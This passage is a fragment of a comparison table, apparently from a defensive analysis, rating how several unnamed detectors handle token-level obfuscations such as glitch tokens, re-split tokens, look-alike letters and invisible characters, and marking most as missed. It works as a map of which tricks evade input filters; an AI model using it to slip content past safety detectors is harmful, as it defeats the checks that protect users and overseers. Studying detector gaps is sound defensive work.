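|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One glitch token | Misses (R) | Misses (R) | Misses (R) | Probably misses (R) | Catches (R) |
| One glitch token, scoring model with another vocabulary | Misses (R) | Misses (R) | Misses (R) | Misses (R) | Probably misses (R) |
| Long string of rare tokens | Unclear (R) | Unclear (R) | Large gap from ordinary text (E) | Catches (R) | Catches (R) |
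| Re-split tokens, detector reads text | Misses (R) | Misses (R) | Misses (R) | Misses (R) | Misses (R) |
| Look-alike letters in a few words | Probably misses (R) | Misses (R) | Probably misses (R) | May catch (R) | May catch (R) |
| Invisible characters | Probably misses (R) | Depends on the tokenizer (R) | Depends on how many (R) | May catch (R) | May catch (R) |
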